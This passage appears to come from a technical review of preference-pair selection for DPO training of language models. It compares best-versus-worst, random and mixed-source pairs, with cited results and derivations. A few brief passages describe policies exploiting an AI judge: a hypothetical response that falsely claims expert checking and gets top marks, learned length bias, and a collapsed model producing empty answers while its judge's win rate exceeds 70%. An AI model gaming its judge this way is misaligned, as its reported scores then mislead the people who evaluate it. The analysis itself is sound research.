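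All 84 trained models beat their starting models. In most cases, the best pairing used μ + 2σ as the chosen response and μ − 2σ as the rejected one. This pairing brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best of five samples with the worst. Close pairs did badly. With μ + 2σ as chosen and μ + σ as rejected, the same model reached only 34.63%.

A repeat with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern in more detail. These are the length-controlled win rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

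| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | not tested |

When the chosen response is the highest-scored, rejected responses work about equally well anywhere from the average score (μ) to two standard deviations below it (μ − 2σ). Win rates drop when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one, and also when it is the worst of the batch. Rejecting a response near μ − 2σ instead of the worst one raised win rates by 7 to 11 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about nine of 400 responses fall below μ − 2σ, so that gain came from moving the rejected response from the worst to roughly the tenth-worst.

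The size of the gap doesn't easily explain the drop at the bottom, since these pairs have the widest gaps. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Pairs of the highest and lowest responses had the lowest training loss of the six pairings whose loss they tracked, yet did not produce the best model. They also argue mathematically that the loss saturates as N grows, because the difference in reward between the extremes keeps widening. But they put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains the policy's implicit rewards instead, so it doesn't follow that a large score gap saturates the loss. The low training loss does show that the policy learned to separate these pairs easily, and DPO gives little weight to a pair once the policy has separated it.

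The worst of 400 responses may also be too rare to matter much. It is on-policy by definition, but the policy may almost never produce anything like it. It may be garbled or cut short, for example, and training the policy to avoid such rare responses would change little of what users see.

Xiao and colleagues also tried rejecting the response closest to μ − 3σ or μ − 4σ. With 200 samples, these gave 44.1% and 43.6%, close to the 43.1% from rejecting the lowest-scored response. They conclude that going beyond two standard deviations brings no benefit. But if the scores follow a bell curve, fewer than 1% of 200-response batches contain a response as low as μ − 4σ. The response closest to that point would nearly always be the lowest-scored one, so the μ − 4σ and lowest-scored training sets would be almost identical. The half-point difference between their results is better read as a rough measure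 of the noise between training runs.

### The best of n and the worst of five

Based on these results, Xiao and colleagues propose choosing the highest-scored of all *n* samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. As *n* grows, the chosen response improves while the rejected one stays merely poor. Win rates rose steadily from 5 to 200 samples for three of the four models, while the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dipped slightly between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, Skywork, win rates rose and then leveled off. A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so these results alone can't show whether the better response or the wider gap helped.

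The recipe uses the worst of five samples as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but its typical rejected response is much closer to μ − σ. In a normal distribution, the lowest of five draws has an expected value of μ − 1.16σ and falls at or below μ − 2σ only about 11% of the time. It would take about 27 draws for the expected lowest value to reach μ − 2σ.

This error probably makes little difference in practice. When the highest-scored response was the chosen one, rejecting a response at μ − 2σ, μ − σ or μ gave win rates within a point of one another. The recipe can succeed without hitting a particular point in the distribution because it avoids the extreme bottom of a large batch. A developer could therefore probably reject an average response and do nearly as well, at least with this reward model and this starting model.

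The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 49.1% for their method with 400 samples, compared with the 48.2% that Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024 for DPO on the same model with best versus worst of five. When Xiao and colleagues ran best versus worst of five themselves, they got 45.2%. Using 80 times as many samples therefore gained about 1 point or about 4, depending on the baseline. The 49.1% matches their result for rejecting the response at μ − 2σ, so the comparison doesn't directly test the worst-of-five rule. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark graded by an AI judge, the new method scored 37.3% and the published baseline 35.2%.

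### Do larger batches find more false winners?

Research on training with math problems raises a different objection to large N. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a program checks each solution's final answer against the known one. The chosen response is a solution that passes, and the rejected response is a random one that fails. A solution can reach the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning, and they argue that larger batches bring more of these false positives into training.

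Their argument concerns which problems enter the training set. A problem produces a pair only if at least one solution passes and at least one fails. With two samples, most hard problems produce no passing solution and drop out. With 16, many of them produce one. If α is the chance that the policy solves a problem properly, and *f* is the chance that the checker accepts an unsound solution, then the share of passing solutions that are false positives is

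$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,f}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,f}$$

The denominator is the overall pass rate, which Rao and colleagues estimate as 1/N for a problem where only one of N attempts passes. Suppose the checker accepts one in ten unsound solutions. If one of two attempts passes, the formula gives an 11% chance that the passing solution is a false positive. The chance rises to 33% for one pass in four attempts and 78% for one in eight. The last figure is so high because the checker would pass one in ten solutions even if all of them were unsound, which is close to the observed rate of one in eight.

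To test the prediction, three people with doctorates in mathematics reviewed 300 solutions by Qwen3-8B that had passed the automatic check. They rejected 28% of those from problems that needed only two attempts to produce both a pass and a failure, 35% from problems that needed three or four, and 49% from problems that needed five to eight. Each group had only 100 solutions, so the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large for that. Two prompted language models showed the same trend but caught far fewer errors. The more lenient one rejected 7% in the easiest group and 13% in the hardest.

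Rao and colleagues also argue that rare solutions pull the policy further from its starting point. To become reliable on a problem that it solves once in N attempts, the policy must change its probabilities by an amount that grows with the logarithm of N. For Llama-3.1-8B, the KL divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, rose from 0.0031 at N = 2 to 0.0071 at N = 16. But N = 16 also produced about three times as many training pairs as N = 2 (16,241 versus 5,246), and training on more pairs would move the policy further whatever they contained.

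The harm to the finished models is less clear. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.9% before training to 21.7% with N = 2 and 20.7% with N = 16. For two Qwen3 models, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly as N increased. When Rao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 5,000 pairs at every N, accuracy was 21.3% for N = 2 and 4, and 21.4% for N = 8 and 16. These figures show no decline at N = 16, although Rao and colleagues describe one.

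They tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing 20% of the correct answers with "0". With N = 16, the policy produced a solution matching the false answer on 28.1% of the affected problems, compared with 4.3% for N = 2. After four rounds, however, the model trained with N = 16 had an accuracy of 19.1%, compared with 12.7% for N = 2. The larger batch produced more bad pairs, but also about four times as many pairs overall.

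These findings apply only partly to pairing the best response with the worst using an AI judge. A pass-or-fail check can't identify a worst response, and the false positives come from admitting harder problems, not from choosing more extreme responses to the same prompt. A developer could reduce these false positives by dropping prompts on which only one of many attempts passes. But an AI judge also gives some bad answers high scores, and such errors are most likely to appear in the highest-scored of many responses.

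### How much margin is enough?

In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared wide and narrow pairs after removing near ties. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images. For each question, language models wrote a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should contain, each weighted from 1 to 3. A prompted judge scored 32 sampled responses against the rubric three times, and each item's final score was the median of the three. The chosen response had to meet nearly all the essential items, the rejected one had to clearly fail some of them, and their total scores had to differ by at least 5 points.

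Among the pairs that met these conditions, Yu and colleagues normally kept the four with the widest gaps for each question. The model trained on these pairs averaged 61.01 on their internal benchmark, compared with 60.76 for random qualifying pairs and 59.96 for the narrowest. The order fits the case for wide pairs, but the widest pairs beat random ones by only a quarter of a point, and Yu and colleagues don't estimate the noise between runs. Random pairs did slightly better on perception and understanding, while the widest pairs did better on reasoning.

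Other parts of the recipe mattered more than the choice between widest and random pairs. The average fell to 58.36 without the rules about essential items, and to 59.34 without a limit on how often one response could appear in the training pairs. Even the narrowest pairs had to meet the 5-point minimum, so the experiment didn't test near ties. It suggests that once the difference within a pair is clear and meaningful, widening it adds little.

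### Small batches, filters and a better judge

Most of this evidence is compatible with pairing the best response with the worst when N is small. The declines Xiao and colleagues found began between 20 and 60 samples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while LLM-jp-4 uses four samples and many other recipes use five or eight. With so few samples, the worst response is an ordinary weak answer, much like the "merely poor" one chosen under the worst-of-five rule, and with exactly five samples the two rules are identical. A developer who samples hundreds of responses has good reason to avoid the lowest-scoring one, but few developers sample that many.

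Filters remove some of the remaining errors. LLM-jp-4 removes pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, and the rubric rules require the rejected response to have a definite flaw. Pace and colleagues discarded pairs that the judge labeled with low confidence, as well as responses that had low probability under the policy. The probability filter targets the rare outliers that a large batch brings in. They report that both filters improved results.

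The judge matters at least as much. Pace and colleagues found larger gains from best-versus-worst pairs when a better judge selected them. Yu and colleagues saw a sharper contrast on three sets of questions about images. Training lowered the model's average score from 81.14 to 75.82 when they sorted its responses only by whether the outcome was correct, but raised it to 82.69 when they used the rubric-based selection. Both versions used the model's own responses, so on-policy sampling was not enough without a good way to select pairs.

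The reply is weakest for late rounds, when pairs are hardest to label. Xiao and colleagues trained for a single round, so their results don't show how small batches perform after the responses have converged. The model whose score gap shrank ninefold over four rounds was trained on best-versus-worst pairs. If its true spread of quality falls 3.5-fold, as the earlier estimate suggests, four samples produce a smaller quality gap than they did at the start. Even with a perfect judge, restoring the original gap by sampling alone would take about 4,000 responses per prompt.

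## The case for pairing samples at random

A developer can also pair responses at random, without controlling the quality gap between them. The developer samples two responses to each prompt, asks the judge which is better, and trains on that preference. Both responses are ordinary output from the current policy, so there is little distribution shift and little risk of training on an unusually bad response from the bottom of a large batch. The judge affects only which response is labeled chosen, not which responses enter training.

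Random pairing needs only two samples per pair, but this saves less than it appears to. Eight samples make either one best-versus-worst pair or four random pairs, each on a different prompt. In the bell-curve model, the expected quality gap between chosen and rejected responses is 2.5 times as wide for the best and worst of eight as for a random pair, however large the judge's error. Four random pairs therefore push the policy toward quality 1.6 times as hard in total, but they also bring twice as much random variation, so their signal-to-noise ratio is about a fifth lower. Random pairing has the better ratio only when the best and worst would be picked from about 24 or more samples, and it needs a large supply of prompts.

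### Online AI feedback

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest form of random pairing in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At every training step, the current policy answered each prompt twice, a prompted language model picked the better answer, and the policy was updated with DPO. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was a large version. The researchers averaged the judge's scores over both orders of each pair to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

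Guo and colleagues compared online DPO with DPO on a fixed set of human-labeled pairs, whose responses came from other models. On a summarization task, human raters preferred the online version in 64% of comparisons and the fixed-data version in 8%, and called the rest ties. The online version also won on helpfulness (59% to 20%) and harmlessness (60% to 4%). On summarization, the fixed-data version got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps, while the online version kept improving. These results favor fresh on-policy pairs over old off-policy ones, but they aren't evidence for choosing pairs at random, because Guo and colleagues never sampled a larger pool of responses to choose from.

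The results depended heavily on the judge's size. On summarization, the online policy beat fixed-data DPO in 82% of automatic comparisons with the large judge, 47% with a small judge, and 36% with a judge the same size as the policy. Guo and colleagues also note that better responses are harder to tell apart, so the method may work less well for stronger policies. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticizes the method for reducing the judge's assessment to a binary label, which discards how much better the winner was.

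### What the policy learns from a random pair

The best theoretical argument for random pairs concerns the direction of the update. Suppose that the policy still equals the reference model, so every pair has the same weight, and that *y* and *y′* are independent draws from the policy. Let *g*(*y*) be the gradient of the log-probability that the policy gives to *y*, which is the direction that raises this probability fastest. If the judge labels *y* chosen with probability *P*, the pair's average push is

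$$(2P-1)\,\big(g(y)-g(y')\big)$$

Over the policy's own responses, *g* averages to zero. Averaging the push over all pairs that the policy could produce therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big]=4\,\nabla_\theta\Pr(y\succ y'),\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta,\; y'\sim\pi_{\text{now}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the current policy, held fixed, and *y* ≻ *y′* means that the judge labels *y* chosen. On average, then, the first step on random pairs goes in the direction that most quickly raises the policy's win rate against its present self. The same calculation for the best and worst of eight gives a different target: a higher chance of coming first in a batch of eight and a lower chance of coming last. Responses that usually finish in the middle hardly matter.

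*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Independently drawn pairs give an unbiased estimate of the direction of improvement, while choosing pairs from a pool optimizes an objective tilted by the selection rule. The paper still favors selection, arguing that a well-chosen pair tends to bring a larger improvement. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a guarantee for simple on-policy sampling. Under its assumptions, an idealized online DPO that always samples from its latest policy has bounded regret, meaning that its total shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long training runs.

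Random pairing also avoids selecting for responses that the judge overrates. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error. If the errors follow a bell curve, random pairing has no advantage here, because they make up the same share of the average score gap in a random pair as in a best-versus-worst pair. It does help when errors are rare and large. Suppose that one response in twenty falsely claims that an expert has checked it, and that the judge always gives such a response top marks. It will be the chosen response in about one random pair in ten, but in about one in three best-versus-worst pairs from eight samples. Switching from random pairs to the best and worst of eight thus makes the false claim about 3.5 times as frequent among chosen responses, but increases the average gap in genuine quality only 2.5-fold.

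### The cost of wrong labels

The main weakness of random pairs is label accuracy, because many of them are near ties, which are hard to label correctly. Wrong labels cancel right ones, so a label accuracy of *p* makes early updates only 2*p* − 1 times as strong as perfect labels would. Matching the signal-to-noise ratio of perfect labels then takes about 1/(2*p* − 1)² times as many pairs. That is 4 times as many at 75% accuracy, 25 times at 60%, and over 150 times at 54%.

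The same factor appears at the end of training. *ROPO* (2024) proves that random label reversals multiply the distance between the preferences DPO learns and one half by 2*p* − 1. If perfect labeling would lead the policy to favor a response 90% of the time and a quarter of the labels are reversed, it learns a preference of only 70%. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) modified the loss to remove this bias when the error rate is known. Their bound on the remaining error still contains the factor 1/(2*p* − 1), so correcting the bias doesn't recover the lost information.

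Measured losses are often milder, which may be because large datasets contain more pairs than training needs. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), reversing 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 55.5% on another. But losses grow faster as labels become nearly random. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm at 50%. If later rounds push label accuracy from 75% toward 55%, random pairing enters the range where each additional error does the most damage.

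Real judges have one advantage over random reversals: their errors fall mostly on the closest pairs, where a wrong label costs little quality. In the label-accuracy model, the average quality gap between chosen and rejected, counting wrongly labeled pairs as negative, is a share *r* of what perfect labels would give:

$$r=\sin\!\big(\pi(p-\tfrac12)\big)$$

At 75% accuracy, the pairs keep about 71% of the average gap, compared with 50% if errors fell at random. At 60% accuracy, they keep about 31% instead of 20%. Measured by quality, matching perfect labels therefore takes 2 times as many pairs instead of 4 at 75% accuracy, and about 10 times as many instead of 25 at 60%. *Impact of Preference Noise* gives some reason for caution, since the three kinds of noise it simulated did similar harm at the same error rate.

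Trying to repair the labels afterwards succeeds and fails similarly. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each pair a weight that can fall from full trust in its label to complete reversal if the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. With 10% to 30% of labels reversed, their policy's win rate did not fall as the share of errors grew. They also prove a limit on how well reversed labels can be detected. If true preferences split 60 to 40 on a pair, even an ideal detector with no other clue to the label's reliability would be wrong 40% of the time about whether it was reversed, compared with 5% of the time for a 95 to 5 split. A developer can therefore hope to catch the most harmful mistakes, but not to correct the labels on near ties.

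None of this helps when the judge's errors all favor the same trait. If the judge's only error is a bias toward long answers, and that error has three times the standard deviation of quality, the score has a correlation of 0.95 with length and 0.32 with quality. The pairs then favor length three times as strongly as quality. Wrong labels still fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, but the chosen response in every mislabeled pair is the longer one. Collecting 25 times as many pairs would only strengthen the preference for length that the model learns.

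Guo and colleagues showed that random pairs readily pass a judge's consistent preference on to the policy. With their ordinary judge, the policy wrote much longer answers than the policies they compared it with. When they told the judge to favor helpful and short answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90, and changing "short" to "very short" lowered it to about 40. Human ratings fell too, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and then 3.26.

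### Random pairs versus active selection

Active learning uses a model's current state to pick the examples most worth labeling. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applied it to DPO. The method first keeps the prompts where the policy's responses are least predictable (highest entropy), then picks the pairs whose responses differ most in implicit reward. A large difference means the policy already strongly favors one response, so if the judge prefers the other, the pair gets a large weight and training corrects a confident mistake. On models of about 1 billion parameters, this improved win rates by 1 to 6% on average.

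In April 2026, Oh and colleagues reported that this advantage had largely disappeared with newer models. They ran online DPO on four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to prompted models of the GPT-5 family. The same judge labeled the pairs and measured the win rate against the starting model. In 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model for which they give full results, random pairs had the higher average win rate. These include all six with a GPT-5-family judge, three of which used Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions:

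| Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

A score of 50% means no improvement, so active selection achieved almost nothing here. One cycle of selecting pairs and training on them also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs, at 181 seconds compared with 9. Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own samples are already varied and relevant enough to make selection unnecessary.

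The main exception was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness prompts. Random pairing lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points with a safety reward model called Beaver and by 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. Results varied greatly among the three random runs in each condition because only some of them collapsed. In one example of complete collapse, with Gemma-2B and Beaver, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the judge's win rate was above 70%.

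However, active selection did not reliably protect against losses in benchmark accuracy. On general instructions with DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average under active selection and gained 1.1 under random pairing. With the stronger Skywork reward model as judge on the same prompts, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B each lost more than 9 points under both methods. With only three runs per condition, a single collapsed run can produce such averages, so it's hard to say which method is safer.

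The study doesn't refute pairing the best response with the worst, because its selector used prompt entropy and the policy's implicit reward margin rather than the judge's score gap. A large implicit margin shows that training has already shifted the policy toward one of the two responses, not that the judge scored one much higher. The selector also compared only two responses per prompt, so it couldn't pick the best and worst of eight.

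Other selectors might do better. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that picking the most uncertain examples yields redundant ones. A method that also spread its choices over varied prompts needed 33% to 68% fewer labels, though it was used to train preference models, not policies.

### Random pairs over several rounds

The most useful experiment would train one policy on random pairs and another on best-versus-worst pairs for several rounds, with the same judge and the same budget. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which also selected pairs by implicit margin. It sampled eight responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B and tried both the pair with the largest margin and the pair with the smallest, as well as simply the first two responses.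 A reward model then labeled the chosen pair.

After one round, the smallest-margin pairs gave the best policy and the largest-margin pairs the worst, with random pairs in between. The policy's implicit rewards already matched the label on 63% of the largest-margin pairs but on only 55% of the smallest-margin pairs. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on the largest-margin pairs makes the policy overfit to preferences it has already learned. If so, Oh and colleagues may have found random pairs hard to beat partly because their selector favored large margins.

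Over three rounds of 5,000 pairs each, the policy trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then declined, while the one trained on the smallest-margin pairs kept improving. The same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the finished policies, so mislabeling is unlikely to explain the decline in that score. This is the most direct evidence that random pairing stops improving the policy in later rounds, but it comes from one model, and the smallest-margin method also discarded half the prompts in each round.

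Within a single round, judge-selected pairs have generally done better than random ones. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, pairing the best of five responses with the worst beat random pairing for all four starting models. In the rubric experiment, random pairs nearly matched the pairs with the largest score gaps, but only after strict filters had removed the near ties.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, tested a way to select pairs without judge scores. Before collecting labels, they calculated which comparisons would best help estimate the parameters that matter most for the final policy. With eight responses per prompt and a budget of 175 labels, a GPT-2 model trained on the selected pairs achieved a better trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model than one trained on arbitrary pairs.

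In their simulations, drawing both responses according to the policy's own probabilities did poorly, and a larger labeling budget barely helped. The simulated policy strongly favored a few responses, so most comparisons involved those few, and the responses differed little in reward. Real policies seldom write exactly the same long answer twice, which should reduce the problem. But in later rounds a policy also produces similar responses with small differences in quality, and random pairing would need to work well in those rounds.

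## The case for mixing in responses from other models

Pairing random samples and pairing the best with the worst both rely on the policy's own responses, so both lose contrast as those responses grow alike. A developer can restore some contrast by adding responses from other models. Another model has different tendencies and mistakes, so its answer may be clearly better or worse than the policy's, which makes the pair easier to judge. That answer may also contain a good idea that the policy would almost never produce, even over many samples.

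Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove a simple version of this last point in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* If a good response never appears in the training pairs, a step of DPO doesn't change its probability. Their proof treats each response's probability as a separate quantity. A real network uses the same parameters for every response, so training on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. The theorem is most relevant to good answers unlike anything the policy generates, since training on the policy's own samples helps those the least.

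Outside responses can also save money, because public datasets such as UltraFeedback already contain them. Their drawback is distribution shift.

### Whole pairs and cross-source pairs

Some developers combine pairs in which both responses come from the policy with pairs in which both come from other models. Others build cross-source pairs, which match one of the policy's responses with one from another model. Adding whole outside pairs teaches the policy what the judge prefers among other models' answers, but the training set still contains pairs of the policy's own responses that the judge rates almost equally, which cross-source pairs would replace.

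The bell-curve model of label accuracy can be extended to cover this. Suppose the quality of the policy's responses has a spread of $q_1$, the quality of other models' responses has a spread of $q_2$, and both have the same average. As before, *e* is the spread of the judge's error. In a cross-source pair, the correlation between the score gap and the quality gap is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{q_1^2+q_2^2}{q_1^2+q_2^2+2e^2}}$$

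Take a late round in which the policy's spread has fallen to a third of the judge's error, while other models' responses still vary by as much as the error:

| Pair | *r* | Label accuracy | Share of the score gap that reflects quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on-policy responses | 0.32 | 60% | 10% |
| One of each | 0.60 | 70% | 36% |
| Two outside responses | 0.71 | 75% | 50% |

Cross-source pairs raise label accuracy from 60% to 70%. An equal mixture of whole pairs raises the average to 68%, but the on-policy half stays at 60%. If one source is better on average, the pairs become even easier to label. The calculation assumes that the judge is not biased toward one source's style, but a real judge may be.

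### Mixing whole pairs in equal shares

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared on-policy pairs, outside pairs and an equal mixture of the two. They trained two policies, Tülu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 models, or from HelpSteer2, a smaller pool that includes some human answers. The on-policy pairs were best-versus-worst pairs, scored by the reward model Skywork. Every run made one pass through the same number of pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

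| Training pairs | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.52% | 8.52% | 24.36% | 24.36% |
| Outside only | 14.23% | 14.74% | 27.87% | 24.81% |
| On-policy only | 15.17% | 15.26% | 27.28% | 25.09% |
| Equal mixture | 20.64% | 21.11% | 29.41% | 29.12% |

The mixture beat the better single source in all four comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.9 points. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points over training on one source, but that figure matches the Tülu results alone. The same calculation for Llama gives 3.0 points.

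The comparison may also overstate the benefit of mixing, because the on-policy training was weak. On-policy pairs from UltraFeedback prompts raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 3 points. Xiao and colleagues raised the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 21 points on the same benchmark using best-versus-worst pairs. The two studies used different models, reward models and settings, and Li and Khashabi acknowledge that they may not have found the best settings. A developer whose on-policy recipe already works well has less reason to expect a large gain from mixing.

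They also sorted the benchmark's prompts by task. For Llama, on-policy pairs gave higher win rates in mathematics (by 5.72 points) and coding (7.02), while outside pairs did better in creative writing (2.85) and personal recommendations (3.29). Response length did not explain the pattern. Perhaps this is because a mathematics problem has a right answer, so the policy gains most from correcting its own mistakes, while a request for a story has many good answers and the policy's samples cover only a few of them. But the 805 prompts fall into 16 categories averaging about 50 prompts each, so a difference of 3 points could easily be chance. The win rate also measures a judge's preference, not whether the mathematics is correct.

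The mixture's advantage may come from better responses as much as from more varied ones. Li and Khashabi tried two ways of getting more varied responses from the policy alone, with four samples per prompt. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, which makes unlikely words more likely, lowered Llama's win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the policy for a response unlike its earlier ones lowered it to 21.4%, below the starting model's. Both methods increased variety, but the reward model scored the responses lower. Responses in the mixture scored far higher.

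Quality also seems to matter when choosing outside pairs. When Li and Khashabi trained Llama on only part of UltraFeedback, keeping the pairs with the highest total reward generally worked better than keeping those with the widest score gap or the least similar responses. Mixing the top 40% with an equal amount of on-policy data improved on the unfiltered mixture. Using more sources seems to matter less. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on responses from several pairs of models raised the average benchmark score by 0.79 points, compared with 0.55 for the average single pair.

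### One response from each source

The most careful test of cross-source pairs is in *AIR*, by He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who also used Tülu-3-8B-SFT as the policy. For each prompt, they collected four responses from the policy and four from other open models, and a prompted judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored each response from 0 to 9. They then built several training sets with four pairs per prompt. These included sets that paired two on-policy responses, two outside responses, or one on-policy response with each of the outside ones. All the training sets had the same distribution of score gaps.

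Models trained on cross-source pairs had the highest average benchmark score, 1.38 points above those trained on purely outside pairs and 2.56 points above those trained on purely on-policy pairs. Cross-source pairs also did best when He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

Matching the score gaps matters because the gap alone can change the result. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues found that pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points beat pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.29 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. Matching rules out the possibility that cross-source pairs won simply because they had wider gaps or more gaps of a useful size.

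A wider *quality* gap could still explain part of the advantage of cross-source pairs. The table of label accuracy shows that the same score gap can reflect a larger quality gap when one response comes from outside. In its late-round example, a 2-point score gap corresponds to an expected quality gap of 0.2 points for two on-policy responses and 0.7 for one on-policy and one outside response. But the expected gap is largest for two outside responses, at 1.0, and those pairs did worse than cross-source pairs. Including the policy's own response therefore seems to help in some other way, perhaps because training then acts on text that the policy might actually write.

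The outside models weren't much better than the policy, either. The judge gave the policy's responses an average score of 6.69, and the simple average for the other 16 models was 6.45. But nine of the 16 scored higher than the policy, so outside responses could often beat the policy's own.

In the main experiment, either source could supply the chosen response. He and colleagues also tried fixing the roles, and scored the results on three benchmarks:

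| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Either source may be chosen | 29.39 |
| On-policy always chosen, outside always rejected | 23.37 |
| Outside always chosen, on-policy always rejected | 15.88 |

The starting model averages 16.87 on the same benchmarks, so always choosing the outside response made the model slightly worse. He and colleagues suspect that the policy learns to tell the sources apart instead of learning what makes an answer good. The size of the score gaps may also have contributed, since their other experiment showed that very wide gaps do badly. The fixed-role sets paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, and He and colleagues don't report matching the gaps in these sets to those in the main set.

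Mixing helped less once the pairs were already well chosen in other ways. After He and colleagues had selected pairs with moderate gaps and high scores, switching to cross-source pairs raised the average from 43.96 to 44.61.

### Adding a small on-policy share

Pan and colleagues approached mixing from the other direction, by adding a few on-policy responses to a dataset of outside pairs. They started with pairs for UltraFeedback prompts and rebuilt 10% or 20% of them. For each prompt to be rebuilt, Tülu-3-8B-SFT wrote eight responses, and a trained reward model picked the best. They paired this response with the original chosen response, and whichever scored higher became the new chosen response. The rebuilt pairs were therefore cross-source pairs too. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

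| Share of rebuilt pairs | Good outside chosen responses | Poor outside chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 27.7% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 27.4% |

Rebuilding 10% of the pairs added 4.9 points when the original chosen responses were good and 1.9 when they were poor. Rebuilding 20% added nothing further. The gain for poor responses may be less than 1.9 points, because the 25.8% baseline matches a dataset whose chosen responses were somewhat worse than those in the mixture. The dataset that does match the mixture scored 26.7%, which would reduce the gain to 1 point.

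Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy responses amplify good outside data but can't make up for bad data. When the original chosen response is very good, it is probably better than the policy's best response most of the time. Many of the rebuilt pairs would then have an outside response as the chosen one and the policy's response as the rejected one. When every pair was arranged this way, He and colleagues found it harmful, but it may be useful in a tenth of pairs.

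There is no agreed share of on-policy data. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for openly released models, started from 96,911 off-policy pairs and 19,444 on-policy pairs (about 17% on-policy). According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), GPT-4o was prompted to score responses from many models, and the highest-scoring response became the chosen one. Li and Khashabi got their best results with equal shares of on-policy and off-policy data, and this held for both of their policies. The right share probably depends on whether the policy's answers are currently better than the outside pool's.

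### Outside responses first, on-policy responses later

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, varied the source between rounds instead of within one. They trained three policies for two rounds, using either outside pairs from UltraFeedback or on-policy pairs in each round. The on-policy pairs were random pairs. PairRM, a small trained model that compares two responses, labeled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

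| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| Outside | None | 27.73% | 20.77% | 5.97% |
| On-policy | None | 34.04% | 13.70% | 4.21% |
| Outside | Outside | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| Outside | On-policy | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| On-policy | Outside | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

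Llama, which Meta had already trained on preferences, learned more from its own responses than from other models' responses in every round. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did best with a round of other models' responses followed by an on-policy round. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, gained little in any setup, and two rounds of on-policy pairs left it slightly below its starting point.

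Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy writes few good responses, so comparing its own samples provides little information about the judge's preferences, and it benefits from varied outside responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the policy benefits most from high-quality pairs, which it can now generate itself.

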